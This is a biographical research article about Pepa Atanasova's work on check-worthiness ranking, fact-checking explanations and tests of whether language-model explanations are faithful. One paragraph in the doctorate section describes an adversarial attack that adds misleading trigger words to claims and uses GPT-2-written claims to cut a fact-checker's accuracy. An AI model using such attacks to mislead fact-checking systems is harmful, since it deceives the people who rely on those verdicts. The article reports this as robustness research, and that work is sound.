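# Pepa Atanasova: from fact-checking research in Sofia to explainability research in Copenhagen

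## Sofia, 2011–2019: finding the claims most worth checking

Pepa Atanasova is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the part of artificial intelligence that deals with text and speech. Since 2024 she has been a tenure-track assistant professor at the University of Copenhagen's Department of Computer Science, where she and Isabelle Augenstein lead the research group CopeNLU, according to a job notice on Informatics Europe's website. She studies whether the explanations that accompany a language model's output reflect how the model produced it. She came to this subject from automated fact-checking.

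### Checking a claim and explaining the verdict

Researchers who want to automate part of fact-checking usually split it into a sequence of steps called the fact-checking pipeline. In the first US presidential debate of 2016, for instance, Hillary Clinton said, "Donald thinks that climate change is a hoax perpetrated by the Chinese." A program first has to pick this sentence out of the roughly 1,400 in the transcript. It then retrieves evidence, such as Donald Trump's earlier remarks on the climate. In the next step, called veracity prediction, it compares the claim with that evidence to predict whether the claim is true. A human expert may still make the final judgement.

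The first step depends on check-worthiness, which is how much a claim deserves to be fact-checked before others. This is separate from whether the claim is true. An accurate sentence can deserve a check because much depends on it or because an opponent disputes it, while a false remark about the weather can go unchecked without much harm. Newsrooms have few fact-checkers, so programs usually rank sentences by check-worthiness, with the most pressing first.

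Explanation comes at the other end of the pipeline. Suppose a model labels a claim about unemployment false and adds that official statistics contradict it. The verdict may have come from the speaker's name alone, because that name appeared with many false claims in the training data. If so, changing the name would flip the verdict, but changing the statistics would have no effect. The explanation would be convincing but not faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually led the model to its output. An editor who accepted this explanation would be trusting the verdict for a reason that played no part in it. Atanasova took up this problem later, in Copenhagen. In Sofia she worked mostly on the first step, choosing the claim.

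### Studies and SiteGround

Atanasova's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a bachelor's degree in computer science (2011–2015) and a master's in artificial intelligence (2015–2017), both from Sofia University "St. Kliment Ohridski". She was teaching programming labs there by 2012. From 2017 to 2019 she worked as a natural language processing scientist at SiteGround, a web-hosting company in Sofia, while continuing to teach and do research.

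Her first publications, from 2016, describe entries to shared tasks, public competitions in which research teams run their systems on the same data and are scored the same way. One system judged answers in web forums, and the other guessed traits of authors from their writing. Preslav Nakov, then a researcher at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, and Ivan Koychev of Sofia University belonged to both teams. Nakov co-authored all but one of her listed papers up to 2019. Lluís Màrquez and Alberto Barrón-Cedeño, also at the Qatar institute, joined for the work on debates. Georgi Karadzhov of Sofia University became a co-author in 2017, when he and Atanasova built a filter for fake news and clickbait.

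Atanasova published the 2017 debate study and the 2018 ClaimRank paper under the name Pepa Gencheva, although her own publication list gives the name as Atanasova. Anyone looking for these papers needs to search for both names.

### The 2017 debate study

Gencheva, Koychev and colleagues set out to predict which sentences of a debate journalists would choose to check. They describe the work in *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* (2019), the open copy of a paper from the September 2017 RANLP conference in Varna. They used the transcripts of four debates from the 2016 US campaign, three presidential and one vice-presidential, containing 5,415 sentences in total. They marked every sentence that any of nine news sources had examined in its published analysis: ABC News, the Chicago Tribune, CNN, FactCheck.org, NPR, PolitiFact, The Guardian, The New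 York Times and The Washington Post.

The nine outlets rarely agreed on which sentences to check. Together they selected 880, but 492 of these were chosen by only one outlet, 57 by five or more, and one by all nine. The number of annotations also varied, with 371 from NPR and 95 from The Washington Post. Gencheva and colleagues attributed these differences to editorial line, since each outlet checked what suited its own coverage and none tried to be exhaustive.

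With such disagreement, a plain yes or no is hard to defend for a sentence that, say, CNN checked and eight other newsrooms passed over. So the team ranked the sentences instead. An editor can read down a ranked list for as long as time allows, and most of the nine sources rarely checked more than 50 claims per debate. The team still trained the model on a yes/no label (whether at least one source had checked the sentence), then sorted the sentences by the model's score for "yes".

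ClaimBuster, an earlier system and the main rival, dealt with disagreement differently. Naeemul Hassan and colleagues had asked students, professors and journalists to label sentences from older debates, and discarded about 60 per cent of the sentences because the labels conflicted. This left a set of sentences without the conversations around them.

The surrounding conversation can matter a great deal to whether a sentence is worth checking. *Automatic Fact-Checking Using Context and Discourse Information* (Atanasova, Nakov and colleagues, 2019), the journal extension of the study, prints the passage around Clinton's remark on climate change. Six sources checked the remark, but none checked her next sentence, "I think it's real." Five checked Trump's reply, "I did not," which contains almost nothing to check when taken alone.

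The team described each sentence with two sets of features. The sentence features cover the text itself: its words, length and tense, the names of people and places in it, and its share of positive, negative or hedging words. They include a reconstruction of ClaimBuster's 1,045 features. The context features cover the surroundings, such as the sentence's position in the speaker's turn, the length of the neighbouring turns, a mention of the opponent's name, and any applause, laughter or cross-talk that followed. They also include counts of negations in nearby sentences and measures of how similar the sentence is in meaning to the turns before and after it. The team used these features to train a support vector machine (which looks for the boundary that best separates two classes of examples) and a small neural network with two hidden layers. They trained each model on three debates and used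 it to rank the sentences in the fourth, in rotation.

To score a ranking, the study used average precision. The precision at rank k, P(k), is the share of check-worthy sentences among the first k. Average precision takes P(k) at every rank where a check-worthy sentence stands and divides the sum by R, the number of check-worthy sentences in the debate:

AP = (1/R) × Σ P(k) × rel(k)

Here rel(k) is 1 if the sentence at rank k is check-worthy and 0 otherwise. If two check-worthy sentences are ranked first and third, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, so average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. If the same two sentences were ranked ninth and tenth, average precision would be (1/9 + 2/10)/2 = 0.16. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of the average precision scores for all the debates.

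| System | MAP | Precision in top 5 | Precision in top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | .164 | .200 | .160 |
| ClaimBuster, online platform | .317 | .500 | .405 |
| ClaimBuster features, retrained, support vector machine | .360 | .400 | .495 |
| ClaimBuster features, retrained, neural network | .357 | .500 | .510 |
| All features, support vector machine | .395 | .650 | .565 |
| All features, neural network | .427 | .800 | .600 |
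| All features except context, neural network | .385 | .550 | .540 |
| Context features only, neural network | .317 | .725 | .465 |

The headline comparison, .427 against .317 for the ClaimBuster platform, slightly overstates the new system's advantage because the platform had been trained on other debates with other labels. When the team trained a support vector machine on the 2016 data using ClaimBuster's features, the score rose to .360. The fairest test keeps the learning algorithm fixed. With the neural network, ClaimBuster's features scored .357, the richer sentence features raised that to .385, and context raised it to .427, so context supplied roughly three fifths of the gain. In an average debate, a newsroom had checked four of the model's top five sentences, compared with two or three when the model didn't use context.

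The work relied on only four debates from one campaign, though, and the same two candidates spoke in three of them. One of the features was the speaker's identity. In 2017 it was unclear how well the findings would apply to other speakers and formats, but the CheckThat! competitions soon provided a partial answer.

The neural network gave a high rank to Trump's claim that the trade agreement NAFTA was one of the worst things ever to happen to manufacturing, though no source had marked it as check-worthy. It missed another of Trump's lines, "It was taken away from her", which was labelled check-worthy only because it was part of a longer annotated passage and gives a fact-checker little to work with on its own. Gencheva and colleagues concluded that some of the apparent false alarms were good candidates for checking, and that the labels needed cleaning.

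The journal version of May 2019 measured the effect of discourse features separately. These features describe how one sentence relates to another (as a contrast, a cause or an elaboration), and they added 1.5 points of MAP on a scale of 100, compared with 4.2 for context. The journal version also reported results for a single network trained to predict the choices of all nine sources at once, with one shared layer and a separate layer for each source. Averaged over the nine, MAP rose from 12.7 for separately trained networks to 13.6. The clear exception was the New York Times, where it fell from 18.7 to 15.0. The outlets therefore seem to share some notion of what deserves checking, although the gain is small and their selections barely overlap.

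### ClaimRank and the forum answers

The team also turned the debate model into a website that journalists could try, described in *ClaimRank* (Jaradat, Gencheva and colleagues, 2018). A user pastes in a text and gets back each sentence with a score and a colour. The user can sort the sentences or ask for the ranking in the style of one particular source, such as PolitiFact. To support Arabic as well as English, the developers translated two of the seven training debates and used word representations that place words from both languages in the same mathematical space. On two test debates, the final version reached a MAP of .319 in English and .302 in Arabic, compared with .161 for a random order. So that the tool could accept any text, the developers dropped the features for speakers and audience reactions, which were part of the context that had helped in the study.

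Atanasova also worked on checking whether answers were true on Qatar Living, a web forum for people who live in Qatar. In 2016 her student team had entered a competition on the forum's questions, which counted an answer as good if it addressed the question, whether or not it was true. Three years later she helped organise a competition that tested whether the answers were true. *SemEval-2019 Task 8* (Mihaylova, Karadjov and colleagues, 2019) asked participants first to separate factual questions from requests for opinion and small talk, and then to decide whether each answer to a factual question was true, false or not factual. For example, one user asked how long a wife could stay on a visit visa. The answer "Maximum period is 9 Months" would have counted as good under the 2016 standard, but it was false because the limit was six months.

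The organisers received 17 submissions for the question task, and the best system classified 84 per cent of the questions correctly. None of the 11 submissions for the answer task judged the truth of answers better than a baseline that always gave the most common label. This was partly because the training and test data differed. Non-factual answers made up 194 of the 495 training examples but 231 of the 310 test examples. The organisers knew about this shift and accepted it because annotation was so slow. Three of them had labelled every answer independently and then discussed each one until they agreed. The result doesn't suggest that the task was easy, but the shift makes it weak evidence of how hard it is for a program to recognise a false answer.

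### The CheckThat! lab

The debate study involved one team, one dataset and one rival, but CheckThat! let anyone work on the problem. It began in 2018 as one of the competitions, or labs, at CLEF, a yearly European conference for evaluating systems that search and analyse text. Atanasova was an organiser in 2018 and 2019, and in both years she was first author of the overview paper that set out the check-worthiness task's data, rules and results.

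For the first edition, described in *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab on Automatic Identification and Verification*, Atanasova, Màrquez and colleagues (2018) assembled five debates and five speeches, totalling 8,946 English sentences, and had most of the material translated into Arabic. They followed the choices of FactCheck.org alone instead of the nine sources. They also corrected the labels by hand, moving some to a neighbouring sentence and marking every repetition of a claim, since fact-checkers comment on a claim only once. These corrections dealt with some of the labelling problems found in the 2017 error analysis.

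Thirty teams registered and seven submitted systems. Prise de Fer won in English with a neural network that used a wide set of features and scored a MAP of .133. It was the only official entry to beat a simple baseline built on short word sequences, which scored .120. Two teams took part in Arabic. The better one machine-translated the test sentences into English and ran its English system on them, for a best official score of .090.

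These numbers are not comparable with the previous year's much higher .427. With nine sources, about one sentence in six had been check-worthy. With FactCheck.org alone, it was about one in thirty, and a random order scored only .049. The 2017 study's best MAP was .115 when it tried to match FactCheck.org alone.

In the 2018 competition, a team from Copenhagen combined its own neural network with the 2017 model of Gencheva and colleagues. The combination scored .115 and came second in the official ranking. The network alone, submitted as an unofficial variant, scored .181, the best English result of the competition. The organisers explained that the 2017 model relied on the structure of a debate, while five of the seven test transcripts were speeches, which have no opponent and no turns. Context, which had helped with debates, seems to have lowered the score on speeches. According to Underline's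 *Pepa Atanasova*, a speaker profile from her doctoral years, two members of the Copenhagen team, Christina Lioma and Jakob Grue Simonsen, became co-supervisors of the doctorate she began in 2019 under Isabelle Augenstein.

*Overview of the CLEF-2019 Checkthat! LAB* (Atanasova, Nakov and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger second edition, with 16 debates, speeches and similar texts added to the data. Forty-seven teams registered for the lab, and 11 entered the check-worthiness task, which was now in English only. Copenhagen won with a score of .166. *Overview of the CLEF-2019 CheckThat! Lab* (Elsayed, Nakov and colleagues, 2021), which covers the whole lab, explains how the winning system worked. The team first trained its network on a large set of unlabelled debates that ClaimBuster had scored automatically, which gave it many rough examples. It then trained the network to rank check-worthy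 sentences above the others, instead of labelling each one separately. No other team built ranking into the training, and without it Copenhagen's score fell to .150.

The winning system read each sentence in isolation, and a variant that also read the previous sentence did slightly worse, at .158. The runner-up, at .160, used the two preceding sentences. These results don't settle whether context helps, since one or two neighbouring sentences provide much less context than the turns, interruptions and applause in the 2017 study. Debates remained harder than speeches, with Copenhagen's system reaching .250 on speeches and .054 on debates. Some of that gap must come from the scarcity of check-worthy sentences in debates, which made up only 46 of the 4,584 debate sentences in the test set, or about one in a hundred, compared with roughly one in 38 for speeches.

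The lab has run every year since. Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues left check-worthiness out of the most recent edition, at the CLEF conference in Jena in September 2026. They asked teams to trace the studies behind scientific claims, verify claims about numbers and dates, and write complete fact-checking articles (*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, 2026).

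## Doctorate in Copenhagen, 2019–2022: explaining verdicts and measuring explanations

In 2019 Atanasova began a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, where her research moved from choosing claims to check to the last stage of fact-checking, explaining a model's verdict. A Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship from the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme funded the work. Of her three supervisors, Isabelle Augenstein co-wrote all seven papers in the thesis, and Jakob Grue Simonsen and Christina Lioma co-wrote four of them.

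Atanasova's CV lists two research internships from these years, at Google in New York (May to September 2020) and at Meta AI Research in Mountain View, California (January to April 2022). The news page on her website gives the topic at Google as "adversarial fact checking evidence extraction". She submitted her thesis on 16 September 2022 and defended it on 8 November. The thesis won two awards in 2023.

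Atanasova's thesis, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), has three parts. The accountability part contains two papers that expose weaknesses in fact-checking models with specially built inputs. The explainability part contains three papers on producing written reasons for a verdict, and the diagnostics part contains two on measuring and improving the quality of explanations. Most of the experiments used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or close relatives of it. These models were standard at the time but are far smaller than today's, so the scores below reflect the state of the field between 2020 and 2022.

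### Extracting a justification

In 2020, most automated fact-checkers returned only a label. In *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) tried to add the short justification that human fact-checkers write. They used LIAR-PLUS, a dataset of 12,836 statements checked by the American website PolitiFact. Each statement has one of six labels, from "true" to "pants-on-fire", a long article analysing it and a brief justification of the verdict. For instance, one politician said that America's last major oil spill from a drilling accident happened in 1969. PolitiFact rated this half-true, partly because two of the world's largest blowouts took place in the United States the year after.

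The articles averaged 39 sentences and the justifications four, so the team treated explanation as summarisation. The model had to pick the four sentences of the article that best explained the verdict. To create training examples, the team found the four sentences in each article that shared the most two-word sequences with the journalist's justification. They then trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to recognise such sentences. They trained a second DistilBERT model to predict the label from the claim and the article.

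The main experiment combined the two tasks in one model. Inside it, each task has its own internal representation of the text, h_E for the explanation and h_V for the veracity label, and each can borrow from the other. In simplified form:

h_E′ = a·h_E + b·h_V

h_V′ = c·h_E + d·h_V

The model learns the four weights during training. If b and c were zero, the two tasks would share nothing at this stage. Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors on both tasks, 0.9 for the explanation and 0.1 for the label.

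The team scored the predicted labels with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six labels. For each label, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall R is the share of claims with that label that the model labels correctly. Joint training helped only slightly. The joint model reached .323, compared with .313 for the model trained on labels alone and .274 for an earlier system that used only details such as the speaker. A model that read the journalist's own justification reached .443, so many of the six-way verdicts were hard to predict even from a good explanation.

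The automatic scores for the explanations conflicted with the human judgements. The automatic measure, ROUGE-2, counts two-word sequences shared with the journalist's justification. Three annotators ranked the explanations of 40 claims from first to third without knowing where each came from. In a separate test, two annotators read each explanation and judged whether the claim was true or false.

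| Explanation | ROUGE-2 | Mean rank for coverage | Mean overall rank | Both annotators inferred the right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist's justification | n/a | 1.48 | 1.58 | 40.3% |
| Model trained on explanations only | 13.51 | 1.89 | 2.03 | 23.7% |
| Joint model | 12.90 | 1.68 | 1.90 | 30.0% |

The joint model matched the journalists' wording a little less closely, yet annotators ranked it higher for coverage and overall quality. Atanasova and colleagues suggested that learning the verdict led it to choose sentences that mattered for the check, even where their wording differed from the justification. But the rankings covered only 40 claims, and the annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was .32 for overall quality and −.10 for whether an explanation contained contradictions. One of the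 three annotators preferred the explanation-only model overall.

The experiment had two larger limits. The system worked from an article in which a journalist had already done the research and reached a conclusion, so it condensed a finished fact-check rather than carrying one out. The experiment also didn't test faithfulness, which is whether an explanation conveys the model's actual reasons. Atanasova acknowledges in the thesis that training a system to imitate human explanations does not guarantee faithfulness.

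Sentences taken from different parts of an article also read badly together. Atanasova, Augenstein and Shailza Jolly built a program that reorders, inserts and deletes phrases and then paraphrases the result, which raised the explanations' reading-ease score on LIAR-PLUS from 58.8 to 66.3 out of 100. Another paper introduced PolitiHop, a small dataset of real political claims that a model can only verify by connecting several pieces of evidence. This work grew out of a master's thesis that Atanasova and Augenstein co-supervised. Later researchers developed a method that writes explanations without training on human-written examples, described in *Generating Zero-shot Abstractive Explanations for Rumour Verification* (2024).

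### Measuring highlight explanations

A highlight explanation gives each input word a score for how much it influenced the output. By 2020 there were many techniques for computing these scores, and they could give conflicting results for the same sentence and model. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020), Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues compared six of them.

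Three of the techniques use gradients, which show how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a word. The simplest, Saliency, uses the gradient as it is. InputXGradient multiplies it by those numbers, and Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Two other techniques alter the input and measure how the output changes. Occlusion blanks out one word at a time, while Shapley Value Sampling estimates a word's average contribution across many random combinations of words. The sixth, LIME, fits a simple linear model that imitates the original model's behaviour on variations of a single text.

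The team applied all six to BERT and two older types of network: a convolutional network, which picks up short word patterns, and an LSTM, which reads a text word by word. The tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another (the e-SNLI dataset), whether a film review is positive, and whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral. People had already marked the important words in all three datasets.

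Atanasova and colleagues scored the techniques on five diagnostic properties. Agreement with human annotators is measured by mean average precision, as in the check-worthiness work, but here a technique scores higher when the words people marked are near the top of its ranking. Confidence indication measures how well the network's confidence can be predicted from the technique's word scores. Each word gets a score for every possible label, and a simple statistical model predicts the confidence from the gap between the scores for the chosen label and those for the rest. A smaller average error is better.

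Two further properties concern consistency. Rationale consistency means that networks that process a text in similar ways should produce similar highlights. To test this, the team ran the same text through pairs of networks with the same design but different starting weights, including some untrained ones. They measured how much the networks' internal activations differed and how much their highlights differed, then correlated the two differences. Dataset consistency applies the same test to pairs of texts within one network.

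Faithfulness is the fifth property. The team replaced the highest-scoring 10 per cent of words with a meaningless placeholder, then 20 per cent, and so on up to 100 per cent, and recorded how the model's performance changed. The faster performance falls, the more the model relied on the highest-scoring words.

In an invented example, a model labels the review "The plot is thin but the acting is truly superb" as positive. Technique A gives the highest score to "superb", and technique B gives it to "plot". Masking "superb" flips the label to negative, but masking "plot" changes nothing, so A has identified a word the label depended on. If the model had instead learned to associate "acting" with good reviews, masking "superb" would have no effect. An explanation that highlighted "superb" would then be unfaithful to the model, even though any human reader would have highlighted the same word.

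One review proves little, so the measure covers a whole test set. Say the model classifies 90 per cent of reviews correctly. When technique A chooses the words, accuracy falls to 60 per cent with a tenth of them masked and to 50 per cent with a fifth masked. With technique B it falls only to 88 and 85. The losses are 30 and 40 points for A, and 2 and 5 for B. Plotted against the percentage of masked words, the area under the curve of losses up to that point is 500 for A and 45 for B:

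A: 10 × (0 + 30)/2 + 10 × (30 + 40)/2 = 500

B: 10 × (0 + 2)/2 + 10 × (2 + 5)/2 = 45

Covering the whole range up to 100 per cent avoids an arbitrary choice of how many words count as the explanation. But a text full of placeholders is unlike anything in the training data, so part of the loss in performance may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing words.

The table gives the average over the properties for BERT, rescaled so that 1 is best.

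| Technique | Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | .201 | .517 | .185 |
| Shapley Value Sampling | .479 | .481 | .667 |
| LIME | .809 | .604 | .553 |
| Occlusion | .523 | .323 | .556 |
| Saliency, L2 norm | .781 | .687 | .696 |
| InputXGradient, L2 norm | .796 | .676 | .754 |
| InputXGradient, mean | .364 | .432 | .307 |
| Guided Backpropagation, L2 norm | .782 | .676 | .685 |

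A gradient technique came first in seven of the nine combinations of network and task, and LIME in the other two. The gradient techniques also took much less computing time than the others. But a network represents each word as a long list of numbers, so a gradient technique gives each word a list of scores, and its results depend heavily on how that list is reduced to a single score. The L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares) worked well, whereas taking the mean more than halved InputXGradient's result on sentence pairs. Positive and negative scores can cancel out in a mean, so 3 and −3 give 0, while their L2 norm is about 4.2.

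The average also hides differences between measures and datasets. LIME, Occlusion and Shapley Value Sampling were best at revealing the model's confidence, probably because they work by measuring changes in its output. On film reviews, which averaged over 800 words, random scores beat both Occlusion and Shapley Value Sampling, so a middling average is weak evidence that a technique explains anything. High faithfulness and high agreement with people did not reliably occur together, so someone who chooses a technique because its highlights look sensible may get one that misrepresents the model.

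In a follow-up paper, the same four researchers trained a model to extract explanations that are faithful, consistent and indicative of its confidence. Training for these properties improved both the explanations and the model's answers, but without human-annotated examples, the explanations still agreed poorly with the ones people chose.

### Verdicts without enough evidence

The accountability papers tested whether fact-checking models could be trusted. In one, Atanasova, Dustin Wright and Augenstein searched for single words that could mislead a model when added to a claim, then had the language model GPT-2 write natural-sounding claims containing them. The fact-checking model's macro F1 fell from .866 on the original claims to .635 on the new ones.

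The other, *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022), written with Simonsen, Lioma and Augenstein, is about what a model does when there is too little evidence to judge a claim. This often happens with new claims, because the relevant facts may not be documented yet. A careful system should then answer "not enough information".

The team trained BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on three datasets of claims with evidence from Wikipedia. FEVER contains fairly simple claims, HoVer has claims that need evidence from several articles, and VitaminC pairs claims with versions of a sentence before and after a factual edit. The team then deleted either a whole sentence of the evidence or a grammatically optional part, such as a date, a number, an adjective or a subordinate clause, so that the remaining text still read naturally. One claim stated that Atlantic Records originally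 released Celine Dion's album *Unison*. The shortened evidence gave only the release date, 2 April 1990, but BERT still labelled the claim as supported.

To find out when the missing part mattered, the team selected 3,000 cases that all three models had judged correctly with the full evidence. All three still treated the shortened evidence as sufficient in 1,000 of these cases and as insufficient in another 1,000, and they disagreed on the rest. Three trained crowdworkers then judged whether the shortened evidence was enough, without using their own knowledge of the subject. Their agreement was high (.81, where 1 is perfect). The team named the resulting test set SufficientFacts.

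When all three models classified the evidence as insufficient, the crowdworkers agreed in 972 of 1,000 cases. When all three classified it as sufficient, the crowdworkers disagreed in 430 of 1,000, so the models' agreement was much less reliable in these cases. The 43 per cent figure does not show how often the models would err in ordinary use, because the team deliberately chose equal numbers of each kind of case. In total, the crowdworkers judged the evidence insufficient in 2,225 cases, and at least one model classified it as sufficient in 1,253 of them, or 56 per cent.

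The models wrongly accepted incomplete evidence more often when it was missing a sentence than when it was missing a phrase. In HoVer, the evidence was insufficient in 156 of the 200 cases where all three models accepted it after a sentence was removed, but in only 55 of 200 after a phrase was removed. Among phrases, the models detected missing dates most easily and missing adverbial modifiers least easily.

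The team then used the same deletions to train the models. For each claim, they created sufficient evidence by adding an irrelevant but similar-sounding sentence to the original evidence, and insufficient evidence by using that sentence alone or deleting part of the original. When training one model, they treated a deletion as removing something essential if the other two models agreed that it had, so nobody had to label new examples by hand.

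They tried using this material in two ways. The first was contrastive learning, which adjusts the model so that its internal representation of the original evidence moves closer to that of the sufficient version and further from those of the insufficient ones. The second, simpler method was to add the new versions to the training data with the appropriate labels. The table shows BERT's macro F1 scores out of 100.

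| Test and training | FEVER | HoVer | VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SufficientFacts, standard training | 59.5 | 58.2 | 58.5 |
| SufficientFacts, contrastive learning | 65.8 | 74.9 | 62.3 |
| SufficientFacts, added examples | 67.2 | 75.0 | 72.9 |
| Original test set, standard training | 87.2 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| Original test set, contrastive learning | 87.6 | 81.8 | 83.0 |
| Original test set, added examples | 87.9 | 81.9 | 83.6 |

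Both methods helped BERT on every dataset, and the simpler one usually helped more. Performance on ordinary fact-checking also rose slightly, so the models did not get better at spotting gaps merely by refusing to answer. The large gains on SufficientFacts probably overstate the practical benefit, because the same deletion method and kinds of model produced both the training examples and the test cases. Results were less uniform in a different test, where the team swapped in evidence from another claim. On VitaminC, the added examples raised BERT's accuracy from 70.0 to 80.7 per cent but lowered ALBERT's from 80.7 to 75.7.

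The training also made the models less likely to judge a claim without evidence. Before it, BERT treated 36 per cent of the claims from HoVer's part of SufficientFacts as decidable when given only the claims. After either kind of training, the figure was below 1 per cent. Some cases remained. RoBERTa, for example, still rejected the claim "The Times is a website" without evidence. Atanasova attributes such verdicts to parametric knowledge, the facts and associations that a model stores in its weights during training.

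## Postdoctoral years, 2022–2024: testing written explanations, and two awards

Atanasova became a postdoctoral researcher in Augenstein's group in September 2022. She joined a project, funded by a Villum Synergy grant, on the effects of trading algorithms that use language processing, but none of the papers on her publication list is about trading. She kept working on explanations and, with Nakov, Koychev and other Bulgarian researchers, built bgGLUE, a benchmark for language models in Bulgarian.

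On 1 September 2023 Augenstein started ExplainYourself, a project on explainable fact-checking, with a Starting Grant from the European Research Council. Atanasova joined it as co-supervisor of two doctoral students. The grant helped fund the doctorate of Jingyi Sun, whose thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), lists Augenstein and Atanasova as advisors.

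### Two tests for written explanations

During her doctorate, Atanasova had tested highlight explanations by masking the words they marked. That method fails for natural language explanations, which give a reason in ordinary sentences, because those sentences may contain words that are not in the input. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) proposed two tests that instead compare a model's outputs on an original input and an altered one.

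Her co-authors were her three doctoral supervisors and two researchers she had not published with before, Oana-Maria Camburu of University College London and Thomas Lukasiewicz of TU Wien and Oxford. Camburu and Lukasiewicz had both helped create e-SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs with human-written explanations that Atanasova had used in 2020. Atanasova and colleagues presented the paper in Toronto on 11 July 2023 at ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics.

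The counterfactual test inserts a word or a short phrase into the input and runs the model again. If the prediction changes, the insertion made the difference, so the new explanation should mention it. In symbols, let y and y′ be the predictions before and after, W the set of inserted words and e′ the set of words in the new explanation. The explanation is unfaithful if

y′ ≠ y and W ∩ e′ = ∅

In one case the team gave the model a description of a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony around him. The model had to predict whether "A tall person in a suit" followed from this, contradicted it or did neither. It predicted "neutral", and its explanation was "Not all men are tall." The team then changed "a suit" to "a blue suit". The model switched to "contradiction", which is reasonable for a man in black, but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", was still about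 height and didn't mention the colour that had changed the prediction.

To find such insertions, the team trained a second language model, an editor, to fill gaps in a text to suit a given label. For each test case, the editor tried four candidates at each of four random positions, aiming for a label the first model had not chosen. As a baseline, the team inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. A program checked whether the inserted words appeared in the explanation. The program would miss paraphrases, so one of the researchers read 800 cases by hand and found none.

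The input reconstruction test builds a new input from the reason given in a model's explanation. If that reason is the real one, the model should make the same prediction again. In the ComVE dataset, the model must pick which of two sentences defies common sense. Given "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", a model correctly picked the second and explained, "Monkeys have short necks." The team then replaced the giraffe sentence with this explanation. Given "Monkeys have short necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", the model changed its prediction to the first sentence and explained, "Monkeys have long necks."

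Most e-SNLI explanations follow a few templates, such as "X is the same as Y", so the team took X and Y as the new pair of sentences if each had a subject and a verb. This worked for only 39 to 45 per cent of the test cases. The team found no workable rules for the third dataset, CoS-E, which has common-sense questions with three possible answers.

### How often the explanations failed

All the models were versions of T5-base, a language model from Google that is very small by today's standards. The team trained it in four set-ups. Either one model produced both the prediction and the explanation or separate models produced each, and the model wrote the explanation either with or without access to the predicted label. The table gives the range across the four set-ups. For the counterfactual test, it combines the editor's insertions with the random ones.

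| Dataset | Cases where an insertion changed the prediction | Share of those where the explanation omitted it | Unfaithful in the counterfactual test, of all cases | Unfaithful in the reconstruction test, of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% | 8–10% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% | n/a |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% | 23–40% |

None of the four set-ups was consistently more faithful than the others. The low reconstruction figures for e-SNLI are partly due to the many cases that the team could not rebuild. Among those it could, roughly 17 to 24 per cent failed. (The paper's text puts the e-SNLI maximum at 14 per cent of all cases, but the highest figure in its results table is 9.7.)

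The counterfactual test searches for failures, so these percentages don't estimate how often an explanation would mislead someone in ordinary use. Atanasova and colleagues note that trying more insertions would probably find more failures. Models usually left random words out of their explanations more often than words chosen by the editor, perhaps because random words were rare in the training data. For example, one random insertion produced the sentence "Nobody ardently hates paying taxes", and a model may leave out "ardently" because it is unlikely to write such a word.

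The meaning of a failure is also somewhat uncertain. An inserted word can shift the model's attention to another part of the text, and an explanation that cites that part would then be partly right. The team argued that the explanation should still mention the insertion, because the prediction would not have changed without it. They presumed that such cases were rare but did not test this. The reconstruction test has a similar weakness, because a real reason may depend on details of the original text that the explanation leaves out. In both tests, passing proves less than failing, and the paper warns that a model with a perfect score could still give unfaithful explanations.

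### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argued in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that tests of this kind measure self-consistency, not faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs with one another, but a model could reach its answer by one internal process, write its explanation by another and still produce two outputs that match. On this view, self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

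The two Heidelberg University researchers also ran the main published tests on 11 open models, with 100 examples from each of five tasks. On e-SNLI, between 1 and 65 per cent of Llama 2-7B's explanations passed, depending on the test. On one task, GPT-2's accuracy was no better than guessing, but it passed the counterfactual test in 91 per cent of cases because its prediction rarely changed when words were inserted, and an unchanged prediction counts as a pass.

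Parcalabescu and Frank proposed their own measure, CC-SHAP, which estimates how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. Of the existing tests, the counterfactual test agreed with CC-SHAP most often. They acknowledge that CC-SHAP still measures self-consistency, but consider it a step closer to the model's internals.

Camburu co-wrote a reply, which appears in an appendix to *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024). She and her co-authors argue that if changing an input changes the output, the model's reasoning depends on that input, and one can then check whether the explanation reflects this. They add that looking inside a model can also mislead, because a method designed to detect a model's knowledge from its internal activations had often picked up unrelated features.

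The reply is convincing when an explanation fails the test. If the word "blue" flips a prediction and the explanation is about height, the explanation has left out something that mattered, whatever happened inside the model. The reply is less convincing when an explanation passes, since a model may mention "blue" only because the word is there.

Siegel and colleagues made the same point about passes when they criticised the counterfactual test. A model that copied its whole input as the explanation would always mention the inserted word, so it would never fail. They also objected that the test treats influence as all or nothing. An insertion that raises a label's probability from 49 to 51 per cent can count as decisive, while a rise from 1 to 49 per cent counts as no influence.

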